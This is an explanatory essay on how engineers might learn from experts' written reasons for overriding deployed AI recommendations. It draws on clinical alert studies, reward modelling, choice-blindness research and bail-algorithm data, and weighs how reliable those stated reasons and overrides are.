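# Learning from experts' written reasons for overriding a deployed AI system

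## Overrides and the reasons written for them

Many organisations run AI systems that recommend an action to an expert, who makes the decision. A doctor can dismiss a suggested prescription, a support agent can rewrite a drafted reply, and a programmer can turn down a proposed change to the code. The software often prompts the expert to write down a reason. These reasons come from people who know the work and saw the actual case, so engineers want to use them to improve the system, but it is much less clear what they should change in response.

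Take an invented case. A hospital's system recommends a drug for a patient. The hospital pharmacist rejects the recommendation and types four words into the comment box: "kidney function too low". (The kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so a dose that suits most patients can build up to a harmful level in someone whose kidneys work poorly.) The system, or the people who maintain it, could respond in at least five ways:

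- Correct this patient's record. Perhaps the system held a test result from last year and the pharmacist had seen this morning's.
- Change a rule. The system may have had the right result and applied too lenient a cut-off, or none.
- Lower its general estimate of the drug, so that it recommends the drug less often to everybody.
- Revise its view of the pharmacist, who may be more cautious about kidneys than colleagues are, or better at spotting trouble.
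- Change nothing, because the recommended dose already allowed for weak kidneys and the pharmacist missed that.

The four words are compatible with all five.

The pharmacist here is the *operator*, the expert who uses a deployed system's output at work and can accept, change or reject it. An *override* is the operator's decision to change or reject that output. The operator's stated reason is the *rationale*, which may be free text, as here, or an item chosen from a menu. An *update* is any lasting change someone makes to the system because of feedback, such as an edited rule or prompt, a stored note, or new weights (the numbers inside a trained model that determine its output).

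Much of the evidence on overrides comes from clinical decision support, software that gives alerts and recommendations to doctors, nurses and pharmacists. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, distinguish advice that recommends an action, such as a screening test, from advice that challenges something the clinician already intends to do, such as an allergy warning. The pharmacist's case involves a recommendation, but most published counts concern warnings, which a doctor overrides by continuing with an order already begun. The software behind these counts is also mostly older in design. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, found that most drug allergy checking systems work from databases of rules. The counts are therefore only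 a rough guide to overrides of systems that learn.

### Accepting, modifying and rejecting

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts an operator's responses to a recommendation into three types. The operator can accept the recommendation by carrying it out as it stands, modify it by carrying out a different but related action, or reject it by doing something else, which may be unrelated to the recommendation.

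How much engineers can learn from an acceptance depends heavily on who accepts. Singh and colleagues imagine an early-career clinician who accepts 95% of the system's recommendations without much scrutiny, so her agreement carries almost no information about any single recommendation. A rejection shows that the operator thought something else was better. If the system also records what the operator did instead, engineers know both the rejected action and the preferred one, which may be an action the system would never have generated. If it records only the rejection, they learn that the recommendation was unwelcome but not what the system should recommend next time.

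Singh and colleagues regard modification as the most informative response. If the pharmacist keeps the drug but halves the dose, the change shows a preference for the half dose over the full one. It also suggests that the recommendation was nearly right but the dose was too high. This ranking of responses is based on an argument about the structure of the data and has not yet been confirmed by measurement. The framework grew out of a live deployment, and its designers say they are still validating its predictions.

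Software often fails to distinguish modifying a recommendation from rejecting it. FHIR's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback*, part of a standard for exchanging health data, allows only two outcomes, "accepted" and "overridden", so halving a recommended dose has to be recorded as one or the other.

Even an accurate log of clicks can give a wrong picture of what people did. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a real system rather like the invented one. In a randomised trial across 15 primary care clinics, the system recommended blood pressure drugs for patients with chronic kidney disease, with the order already ticked. Doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts and postponed another 14.6%. When they accepted an alert and placed an order to start an ACE inhibitor (a common type of blood pressure drug), they signed it only 33% of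 the time. Yet doctors who saw the alerts signed orders in line with the advice more often than doctors who did not see them (49.9% against 34.6%), partly by ordering outside the alert. Some of those who clicked "override" may therefore have taken the advice by another route. The team also found four cases of the opposite problem, in which a doctor seems to have signed a drug order by mistake. One came to light when the patient asked about a medicine they had never taken.

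One comment in that trial, "on hold due to renal function", was very close to the pharmacist's. The researchers treated it as a postponed decision and classified it under bad timing rather than wrong information. Someone else could easily have read it as an objection to the drug.

### From choices to rewards

Preference learning is a family of methods for turning choices into numbers. Nobody has to rate an action on a scale. The method needs a collection of pairs, each marked with the option that somebody preferred, and it gives every option a score, called its reward, so as to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, on which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) also builds its account. The chance that a judge prefers option *a* to option *b* is the logistic function of the difference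 in their rewards:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

If the rewards are equal, the chance of choosing *a* is 50%. It rises to about 73% if *a* is one point ahead and about 95% if *a* is three points ahead. It never reaches 100%, so the model allows for an occasional odd choice. Only the gap between rewards matters, so adding ten to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the resulting reward as a proxy learned from comparisons, "not an absolute measurement device".

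A *reward model* is a model trained on human judgments to score outputs, including ones that nobody has judged. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe. Engineers add a small layer to a language model so that it produces a single number, then train it to score the preferred answer in each judged pair above the rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, they then train the system that people will use to produce outputs with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. In this second stage, the judges' opinions reach the system only through the reward model, so training can build the reward model's errors about those opinions into the system.

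An override fits this scheme, with the operator's own action as *a* and the recommendation as *b*, but the formula has no place for the rationale. The rewards may depend on the patient's data (the notation above leaves that out), but only on data the system has. Suppose the system recommends the drug to 100 patients who look alike in its records. Pharmacists accept 70 of the recommendations and reject the other 30, all for patients with weak kidneys that the records do not show. The best-fitting difference in reward between giving the drug and withholding it is ln(70/30), or about 0.85, for all 100 patients. That is too low for the 70 and much too high for the 30. The comment "kidney function too low" contains the fact that the model lacks, but a method that keeps only the choice discards the comment.

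### Plenty of rejections, few written reasons

Hospital clinicians override many of the alerts they receive. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. For alerts about kidney function, the closest type to the pharmacist's case, the range was 74.4% to 97.1%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled results on drug interaction warnings and found an override rate of 79.8%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that clinicians at a large academic hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 drug allergy alerts they received in 2023.

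Some of the spread in override rates probably comes from differences in what counts as an override. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and counted dismissing an alert, responding to it only in part, and not responding at all as overrides. Scrolling past an alert is much weaker evidence of disagreement than arguing with it. Ten of the 22 reviews reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, but only three reported how often they were right to do so.

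Rationales are far rarer than overrides, partly because experts aren't always asked for them. *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2024) notes that only some systems request a reason, and that those that do may offer a menu, a text box or both. American certification rules for health-record software require that certain users can export feedback data. According to the government page *Decision support interventions* (2025), these data must show the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date and the location, but must include the user's feedback only "if applicable".

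Few people type a reason when the software gives them a free-text box. The largest count comes from *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022), which covers two and a half years of records from two hospitals in Riyadh. Doctors overrode 4.23 million alerts, 95.2% of the total. The software showed them a menu of reasons and then a prompt for free text, and they entered text 13,461 times, for 0.3% of overrides. Of those entries, 68% were nonsense, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Around 4,300 comments had any content, about one for every thousand overrides.

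Most entries recorded through the menu did not explain the override. In 37.7% of overrides the entry was "no overridden reason selected", and in another 43.3% it was "physician approved override", from which an engineer can learn only that a physician overrode the alert.

Clinicians elsewhere write reasons somewhat more often. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of American primary care, clinicians explained 18 of 496 overrides (3.6%) in free text. In the kidney disease trial, doctors left 98 comments on 1,243 alerts, perhaps because they had to accept, postpone or give a reason to get past each alert. Users of one hospital's chatbot also rarely left written feedback, so the scarcity is not limited to drug alerts.

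One person could read 4,300 comments in a few days, and a single accurate comment may be enough to expose a broken rule. But 4,300 are too few to train a reward model that has to cover every drug and every kind of patient, and the people who write comments are unlikely to be typical of those who override. Anyone learning from overrides at scale will therefore work mostly with overrides that have no comment.

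### A failure to comply, or a lesson for the system

People who study overrides disagree about what an override is. Some see it as a clinician's failure to follow the system's advice, and a high override rate as a problem to reduce. Légat and colleagues, for example, list doctors' reasons for overriding under "nonadherence" and want more specific alerts so that override rates come down. This view does not have to blame the doctor. Much of the literature attributes overrides to alert fatigue, the decline in people's responses to a warning they have seen too many times, which is largely the fault of whoever configured the warnings.

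An override can also be read as feedback for improving the system. Boxwala and colleagues treat analyzing the reasons as part of keeping a system's medical knowledge up to date. In their example, clinicians who prescribe high-dose opioids after surgery keep choosing "benefits outweigh risks", and the hospital adjusts the alert threshold in response. Singh and colleagues go furthest, calling the compliance reading "exactly wrong" and proposing to treat each override as preference data for training a reward model.

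Singh and colleagues overstate the contrast a little. Poly and colleagues, who are very concerned about inappropriate overrides, also conclude that the alerts doctors mostly override for good reason should be the first candidates for revision. That is already a way of learning from overrides, though a slow one, in which a committee reviews override totals and adjusts or turns off an alert. Singh and colleagues add the idea of learning from individual decisions, with a trained model in place of the committee.

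People who hold the compliance reading and people who hold the lesson reading would both be pleased to see the override rate fall, but they would ask different questions about the pharmacist's override. The first group would ask why the pharmacist did not follow the advice, and the second would ask what the pharmacist had noticed. Either question could be the right one. If this morning's test confirms that the patient's kidneys are failing, the system can learn from the override. But if the pharmacist misread an old result, the recommendation was sound, and learning from the override would make the system worse.

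## What a stated reason means, and whether it is true

To learn from the pharmacist's override, an engineer has to know what caused it, because different causes need different repairs. Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types by cause and name the part of the system that should be changed in response to each type. Their running example is a recommendation that a primary care clinician start a heart failure patient on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospitalization for heart failure by about 26%.

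| Type | Cause of the override | What should change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something about the patient that is missing from the system's data | The patient data the system takes in | The patient has stopped taking a medicine and the chart does not show it |
| Judgment | The clinician has the same information and disagrees | The reward model | An experienced doctor turns the drug down because the patient's potassium is high |
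| Workflow | The clinician agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools to act | Nothing: engineers leave the override out of the training data | There is no time to counsel the patient at this visit |
| Protocol | A local rule takes precedence | The system's description of the organisation | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval |
| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | The estimate of that clinician's skill, and perhaps the support on offer | A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug refers the patient to a specialist |

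Most of the possible explanations for "kidney function too low" fit in this table. The override belongs under context if the pharmacist had seen a newer test result, and under judgment if the pharmacist had the same result as the system but wanted a stricter cut-off. But the table has no row for an ordinary mistake, such as missing that the dose already allowed for weak kidneys. Someone sorting the overrides would probably file such a mistake under judgment, which would teach the reward model something false, or under capability, which would be unfair to a pharmacist who knows the drug well.

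The workflow row is also debatable. A doctor who overrides the recommendation because she has no time today isn't objecting to the drug, so it makes sense to keep the override away from the reward model. Something else may still need to change, such as when the recommendation appears. In the kidney disease trial that Samal and colleagues describe, the alert came up as the doctor opened the patient's chart. One doctor replied with a useful complaint about workflow, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (a BPA is an alert in that software).

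Clinicians do not label their overrides with these types, so Singh and colleagues propose inferring the type from patterns in who overrides what. The reason the clinician gives is the other obvious clue.

### What the menus let people say

The largest collection of coded reasons is in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019). Ten American healthcare organisations supplied their 2016 records of drug interaction alerts, which included about two million reasons for overriding them. The organisations' menus of reasons ranged from three to 100 options and together held 177 different reasons, which the team sorted into 12 categories. Three categories made up 78% of all choices: "will monitor or take precautions" (40%), "not clinically significant" (20%) and "benefit outweighs risk" (18%). One organisation,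 which required a reason for every override, supplied two-thirds of the data, so these percentages largely reflect what was on its menu.

The 12 categories don't line up well with Singh and colleagues' five types. "Not clinically significant" includes both "disagree with recommendation", which sounds like a matter of judgment, and "does not apply to patient", which could mean that the system's data are wrong. The most common category, "will monitor", is even harder to place, because a doctor who chooses it accepts that the danger is real and goes ahead anyway, which is hardly disagreement with the warning.

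In another category of about 12,000 overrides, clinicians agreed with the alert outright. A typical reason was "order this agent, will stop other drug". Some of the systems didn't let doctors stop the older drug from inside the alert, so a doctor who wanted to follow the advice had to override the alert first. A reward model trained on those clicks would treat them as rejections of the advice.

"Error in data", the reason an engineer could act on most directly, accounts for only 0.1% of choices, but only two of the ten organisations offered it. None of the 177 reasons states that the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to do something; the nearest are phrases such as "defer to pharmacist". This is seldom an issue with drug interaction warnings, because the doctor has already chosen the drug. But if a system recommended new treatments and used a similar menu, overrides made for lack of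 skill or confidence would be recorded under some other reason.

Boxwala and colleagues used a wider range of sources for their 2024 taxonomy, which draws on 30 articles and on 150 reasons from six organisations. It covers patients' preferences, costs and bad timing. The 2025 version has 28 subdomains in six domains. Its suggested wordings include "Don't know how", although in the example given, a patient chooses it.

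The 2024 taxonomy sorts the reasons people give, and it comes with an explicit warning that it is not meant for analysing what went wrong in the software. For example, a clinician might cite a contraindication (a condition that makes a treatment unsafe), and a later investigation might trace the fault to incomplete data, because the condition was missing from the patient's record.

The category a stated reason is sorted into can also change. In 2024, "patient has contraindication" was listed under "does not apply to patient", but by 2025 it was listed under concerns about health outcomes. The pharmacist's "kidney function too low" is a contraindication, so it would have moved too, from a category that suggests missing context to one that suggests a judgment about risk.

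### One phrase, several causes

Suppose a doctor rejects the heart failure drug with the words "not appropriate for this patient". The phrase is compatible with four types, which call for four different changes. The patient may have mentioned something that is not in the chart. The doctor may have weighed the same facts as the system and reached the opposite conclusion. The clinic may reserve the drug for cardiologists. Or the doctor may never have started anyone on it and not want to begin with somebody this frail. Only workflow is a poor fit, because a shortage of time has little to do with the patient.

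A doctor in the kidney disease trial gave a very similar reason, "not appropriate, seeing neph", meaning that a kidney specialist was treating the patient. Samal and colleagues classified this as an alert that had reached the wrong person. Under Singh and colleagues' categories, it could be context (the system had no data on the specialist), protocol (the practice leaves such drugs to specialists) or capability (the doctor was uneasy about the drug). To narrow this down, engineers could look for the specialist's appointments in the record and check whether the same doctor starts the drug in other patients.

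Comments that name a fact are much easier to interpret. Doctors in the trial also wrote "Repeat BP normal", "home BP excellent" and "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease, the condition that had triggered the alert). Someone can check each of these, and each suggests something wrong or missing in the data. "Elevated K, will increase Toprol instead" is more informative because it gives both the problem (high potassium) and the drug the doctor preferred. "Pt is elderly and within range of SBP <160" gives the doctor's judgment that a higher blood pressure is acceptable in an older patient, along with the threshold.

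The menu in the same trial was far less informative. Its options were to repeat the blood pressure measurement, order a different dose, discuss the matter with the patient, review the chart, or "other". Doctors chose one of the first four in 661 of 742 overrides (89%). All four are promises to do something later, so a doctor who simply thought the advice was wrong had to make one of those promises or choose "other". The comments show that some doctors disagreed with the alert, but counting the menu choices would suggest that almost none did.

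### Checking reasons against the chart

Some reasons are claims about the patient, such as "has already tolerated this combination". Others are promises, such as "will monitor", or opinions, such as "benefit outweighs risk". Researchers can often check the claims and promises against the medical record.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports such a check, on drug interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011 at 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. To override an alert, a clinician had to choose one of five reasons. The researchers sampled 496 overrides and excluded those in which the drug combination itself looked unsafe, which left 338. (The next section covers how often overrides are justified.) A pharmacist then read the charts to check whether each stated reason was true. A doctor independently reviewed 80 of the charts, and the two agreed closely (kappa 0.84,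 where 1 is perfect agreement).

| Reason chosen | Overrides checked | What the reviewers looked for | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | The relevant test, ordered within a set period | 43 (35.5%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | The recommended change, or monitoring and any change it called for | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | Enough time on the newer drug for its level in the body to settle | 63 (80.8%) |
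| "Other", with no explanation | 80 | Any likely reason in the notes | 70 (87.5%) |

Of all the stated reasons, promises to monitor held up worst when checked. The reviewers found no evidence that clinicians had followed through on nearly two-thirds of them. This was also the most common reason, chosen in 44% of the 496 overrides. It was the most common in Wright and colleagues' data too, and in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, where doctors at a single hospital chose it for 33% of overrides.

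A missing test does not prove that the doctor was insincere. Many doctors probably meant to order the test and forgot. Some drugs also had strict deadlines (three days for methotrexate, compared with 12 weeks for some other tests), and a test done at an outside laboratory might not have appeared in the chart. The published percentages imply that the reasons given by staff physicians, the more experienced group, were borne out in a little under half of cases, compared with about three-quarters for everyone else.

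Charts supported claims about the past more often than promises. They supported "already tolerated" in 63 of 78 cases. (Clinicians chose this reason 78 times, though the wording of the paper's abstract suggests that none of the 78 claims had support.) Perhaps the most surprising result is that the notes held a plausible explanation for 70 of the 80 "other" entries that clinicians left blank. In 47 cases the patient had been on both drugs before.

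Most of the 18 free-text explanations were informative. In six cases another clinician had recommended the drug, and in three the doctor had already told the patient not to take the two drugs together. In four the medication list was out of date because the patient no longer took one of the drugs, and an engineer could act on those four straight away.

These numbers describe only frequent overriders. The researchers ranked clinicians who had received at least 20 alerts by how often they overrode them, kept the top 62 and drew eight overrides from each. These clinicians may well click through the reasons faster than their colleagues do. If so, clinicians in general would keep their promises to monitor more often, but the study has no data on the others. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, on drugs that can damage the kidneys, used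 a better design for this purpose, taking 100 of its 300 overrides from clinicians outside the high-override group, but it mainly examined whether the overrides were justified.

### Getting past the box

Some stated reasons are false because the person just wanted to dismiss the prompt. Wright and colleagues note that when software requires free text, users often type a space or random characters, and they suspect that many people given a menu pick the first item or any item. Their own data contain signs of this. In about 85,000 cases (4%), clinicians explained overriding a drug interaction alert with a reason that the researchers judged irrelevant to drug interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant". Many of the organisations used the same list of reasons for every kind of medication alert, so irrelevant reasons appeared on the menu. The true number of careless choices is probably higher,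 since a random click on a relevant reason can't be distinguished from an honest answer.

The menu data from the two Riyadh hospitals, where most free-text entries were nonsense, show the same thing. According to Alsaidan and colleagues, doctors chose "physician reviewed drug interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 drug interaction alerts. So they must have chosen that reason at least 19,500 times for other alerts, most likely the duplicate-drug alerts that made up four-fifths of the total.

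Most of the options on that menu named the person who had approved or reviewed the order, and none gave a fact about the patient. Many of the readable comments likewise said only that a doctor had made the decision ("allowed by doctor", "DR DECISOON"). A few were more informative, such as one explaining that the patient was struggling with refills due at different times and so had received all the prescriptions that day. That would explain a duplicate-drug alert, and it suggests a change to the rule.

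Requiring a reason gets more answers but does not ensure that they are good. In Wright and colleagues' data, the organisations that made reasons optional got them for between 8% and 82% of overrides. Doctors in the kidney disease trial could postpone the alert without giving a reason, and Samal and colleagues suspect that some did so to avoid explaining themselves.

### Writing for other readers

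Engineers are rarely the only audience for a reason. Wright and colleagues list four purposes for collecting reasons: to show, in case of a malpractice claim, that the doctor knew of the danger; to save the pharmacist a phone call; to make the doctor reconsider; and to help people improve the alerts. Only the last depends on the reason explaining what was wrong with the advice. A doctor worried about being sued has good cause to choose "aware of interaction, will follow/monitor", which puts on record that the doctor saw the warning and acted responsibly. None of these studies measured whether fear of lawsuits makes reasons less true. But the popularity of "will monitor", together with the low rate of monitoring, is what one would expect if many doctors chose their reasons with the record in mind.

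Some hospitals put clinicians' explanations for overriding alerts in the chart, where colleagues can see them, hoping that nobody wants to be seen giving a poor reason. Researchers call this an accountable justification. In *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions*, Brown, Zelch and colleagues (2022) collected 560 of these explanations from 50 clinicians in Chicago. The alerts concerned opioids, risky medicines for older patients and unnecessary tests. If a clinician left the box empty, the system added "No justification was given" to the chart.

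Clinicians wrote something 64% of the time, far more often than in Riyadh, though the average entry was only 29 characters long. Three doctors then judged whether each explanation supported the decision. They rated 29% of the explanations appropriate, 6% inappropriate and 65% uncertain, and had to discuss 70% of them to reach agreement. The doctors could not see the rest of the chart, so the "uncertain" ratings mostly reflect how little the explanations contained.

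Some of the ratings suggest that if a hospital rewarded explanations for sounding appropriate, its clinicians could easily learn to give a stock phrase every time. The raters accepted "benefits outweigh the risks, patient understands the risks", which would fit almost any prescription. They marked as uncertain a more specific comment, which said the patient knew about the danger of sedation and falls from sleeping medicines.

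Patients may also read the reasons. Boxwala and colleagues point out in their 2025 report that many patients can now see their notes, and they advise wording reasons respectfully and without judgment. The advice is sensible, but it makes some true reasons harder to write down. A doctor who rejects a drug because the patient probably won't take it properly may write a more tactful reason instead.

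### People's access to their own motives

Even a clinician who tries to be honest may give the wrong reason. The classic argument for this is Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their experiments, recounted in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position. People explained their choices by citing differences between the pairs that did not exist.

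Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people which of two faces was more attractive, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they didn't notice, they explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness. A digest by the British Psychological Society reports that these explanations were as detailed, confident and emotionally engaged as explanations of real choices, so a reader could not have identified the false ones by their tone.

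Wu repeated the experiment with a task from AI training. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of chatbot answers. On four of each person's 20 trials, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. Participants did not object to 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, but when shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate".

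There has been some dispute over what these results mean. In 2006, Moore and Haggard published a commentary on choice blindness in *Consciousness and Cognition*, and Hall, Johansson and colleagues replied the same year in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*. They described the legacy of the 1977 paper as mixed, because it was very widely cited but no experimental programme had continued its work, and they offered choice blindness as a way to do so. A later doubt is whether people who don't report the swap really missed it. Wu cites pupil measurements from 2025 which suggest that some of them register it.

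Wu also found that some participants who did not object to a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and that 40% showed some sign of awareness during or after the task. Wu argues that this makes no difference to AI training, because the wrong label goes into the data either way. But it does matter to anyone who also collects written reasons, because a reason that fits the original choice and clashes with the recorded one is a sign that the record may be wrong.

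It is unclear how much of this carries over to experts at work. The participants were judging faces, stockings and chatbot answers, with little at stake and no strong views beforehand. Wu reports that participants in an experiment on moral attitudes, where people do have views, caught between a third and a half of the changes. A pharmacist who has just read a laboratory result also has a more solid basis for a decision than somebody choosing between identical stockings. The experiments show that people can give a convincing reason that played no part in their decision, but not how often pharmacists do so.

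They do give grounds for caution about asking for reasons afterwards. Suppose a doctor in the kidney disease trial clicked "override" but then ordered the drug by another route. If an analyst later showed the doctor the log entry and asked why they had rejected the advice, the doctor might well give a reason, even though they had in fact followed it.

An expert's mistaken account of their own motives matters for some uses and not for others. Suppose the pharmacist turned the drug down mostly out of habit and then wrote "kidney function too low", and the patient's kidneys are failing. The comment can still be used to correct the record because it is right about the patient. But to tell judgment from capability, engineers need to know why the pharmacist turned the drug down, and that is the most awkward question to answer honestly.

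### What can be learned from a false reason

An override can be reasonable even when its stated reason is false. In the Harvard-affiliated practices, the reviewers had already accepted the drug combination in all 121 of the "will monitor" cases they checked, including the 78 in which they found no monitoring. If an engineer discarded those 78 overrides because the stated reason was untrue, some reasonable decisions about drugs would be lost, but taking the reason at face value would mean believing that the patients had been tested.

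The broken promises to monitor suggest changing the software around the recommendation. Wright and colleagues found that choosing "will monitor" almost never ordered a test. It usually just recorded the intention, and the doctor had to order the test separately. They recommend letting doctors order the test from inside the alert. The system would then have a record of the test itself, which is more useful than a record of the intention. For the blank "other" entries, it makes sense to search the notes, since the explanation was usually there. Thousands of entries like "Gjgfh" are good evidence that the text box needs to be redesigned or removed.

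For an individual comment, the useful question is how much more often people write it when it is true than when it is false. Let *F* be a fact, such as "this patient has weak kidneys", and *R* the reason someone gave. Bayes' rule gives the odds of the fact once the reason is known:

$$\frac{P(F \mid R)}{P(\text{not } F \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid F)}{P(R \mid \text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)}$$

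Suppose 30% of the patients for whom pharmacists reject a certain drug have weak kidneys. Pharmacists write "kidney function too low" for 60% of the patients with weak kidneys and, by mistake or habit, for 5% of the others. The comment then raises the chance that a patient has weak kidneys from 30% to about 84%. If pharmacists wrote it for 50% of the others, the chance would rise only to 34%. If they write "not appropriate for this patient" equally often in both groups, that comment leaves the chance at 30%, even if they mean it sincerely.

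Reading reasons this way requires checking a sample of them against the facts, including cases in which people gave a different reason, but it doesn't require deciding whether a particular pharmacist was honest. The 35.5% figure for monitoring lacks a comparison with cases in which doctors chose other reasons. If those doctors ordered the same tests 10% of the time, then doctors who wrote "will monitor" were more likely to order them, even though they often didn't follow through. If those doctors also ordered the tests about 35% of the time, the phrase gave no information about monitoring.

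## How often the person who overrides is right

Training a system on overrides makes sense only if the people who override it tend to be right. Singh and colleagues state this assumption ("An override is not noise. It is a signal") and argue that the clinician has reviewed the recommendation, weighed it against what they know of the patient, and chosen something else. That describes a careful override, but studies in hospitals, courts, retail and child welfare have measured how often real overrides turn out well, and the results range from nearly always to worse than picking at random.

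### Drug alerts

Most of the medical evidence concerns medication alerts. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, a pharmacist or doctor typically read the charts for a set of overrides and judged each override against criteria based on guidelines and earlier research. Fifteen of the 23 studies report the share of overrides judged appropriate, and the share varies widely.

| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
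|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83% to 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% to 98% |
| Drug not on the preferred list | 57% to 83% |
| Dose | 44% to 89% |
| Drug interaction | 0% to 84% |
| Older patients | 14% to 57% |
| Kidney function | 12% to 88% |

(These ranges come from the review's study-by-study results. Its abstract gives different ones, and at least one figure there, 63.4% for allergy alerts, looks like an override rate that ended up in the wrong place.)

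Some of the variation comes from the type of alert. Nanji and colleagues' 2014 study of outpatients, one of the 15, covered several types. Its reviewers approved of 92% of allergy overrides but only 12% of overrides about drug interactions and 12% of those about kidney function. Doctors are often right to override allergy alerts because so few of these alerts matter. Poly and colleagues cite work in which only about a tenth of allergy alerts involved both a definite match with the patient's recorded allergy and a potentially life-threatening reaction.

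Even for one type of alert, the share of overrides judged appropriate can vary widely. In intensive care records from 2009 to 2011, reviewers judged 27% of kidney overrides appropriate. In intensive care data from 2016 and 2017, largely the same research team put the figure at 87.5%. The review does not explain the difference. An engineer deciding how far to trust "kidney function too low" could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two studies.

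The close agreement among reviewers in these studies (kappa 0.79 to 0.97) shows only that they applied the criteria consistently. Harm to patients is better evidence that the criteria distinguish good overrides from bad ones. In the 2016–17 intensive care study, the team counted 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Hindsight may have widened that gap if the reviewers could see the harm in the chart while judging the override.

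### Predicting deaths in hospital

When a system makes a prediction, researchers can compare the operator's opinion with what happened. *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that estimates an inpatient's risk of dying. The model's alerts prompt hospitalists (doctors who care for inpatients) to talk with the patient about the goals of care, and the doctors can record whether they agree with the alert. Between December 2020 and December 2024, doctors responded to 1,830 alerts and disagreed with 15.7% of them.

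The team then compared two ways of narrowing down the alerts, which covered patients with a risk score of at least 25%. One kept only the alerts that doctors agreed with, and the other kept only those with scores of 50% or more, regardless of what doctors thought. Both were poor at identifying the patients who died within 30 days, with an AUC of about 0.55 to 0.57.

AUC stands for "area under the curve" and measures how well a score separates two groups. Choose at random one patient who died and one who survived. The AUC is the chance that the patient who died had the higher score, counting a tie as half. A coin flip gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the "score" is only a yes or a no, as with a doctor's agreement, the AUC depends on two numbers. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of patients who died whose alerts the doctor agreed with. Specificity, *c*, is the share of survivors whose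 alerts the doctor disagreed with. The doctor ranks a random pair correctly with probability *sc* and ties them with probability *s*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *s*)*c*, so

$$\text{AUC} = sc + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(1-c) + (1-s)c\big] = \frac{s + c}{2}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 of 1,000 patients with alerts die. Doctors agree with the alerts for 360 of them, and disagree with the alerts for 120 of the 600 survivors. The doctors' sensitivity is 90%, their specificity is 20% and their AUC is 0.55. They disagree 160 times, and the patient lives in 120 of those cases (75%). That record is less impressive than it sounds, because 60% of all the patients live. How often overrides turn out right means little unless it is compared with the outcomes of cases in which nobody objected.

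The low AUC does not show that the doctors had poor judgment or that the model was poor. Every patient in the comparison already had a high score, and it is harder to rank very sick patients against each other than to tell them from healthy ones. A doctor might disagree with an alert for reasons unrelated to survival, for instance because the conversation had already taken place. Agreement was also followed by many more referrals to palliative care and changes to resuscitation orders, which could affect who died within 30 days.

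Saleska and colleagues found that relying on the doctors caught more of the patients who later died than the 50% threshold did, but raised more false alarms. They think this may be preferable when the aim is to start a conversation. The doctors' disagreement added little as a correction to the model's predictions. Doctors disagreed more often about younger and less severely ill patients, and a mortality model probably already includes age and severity of illness.

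### Judges deciding on bail

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

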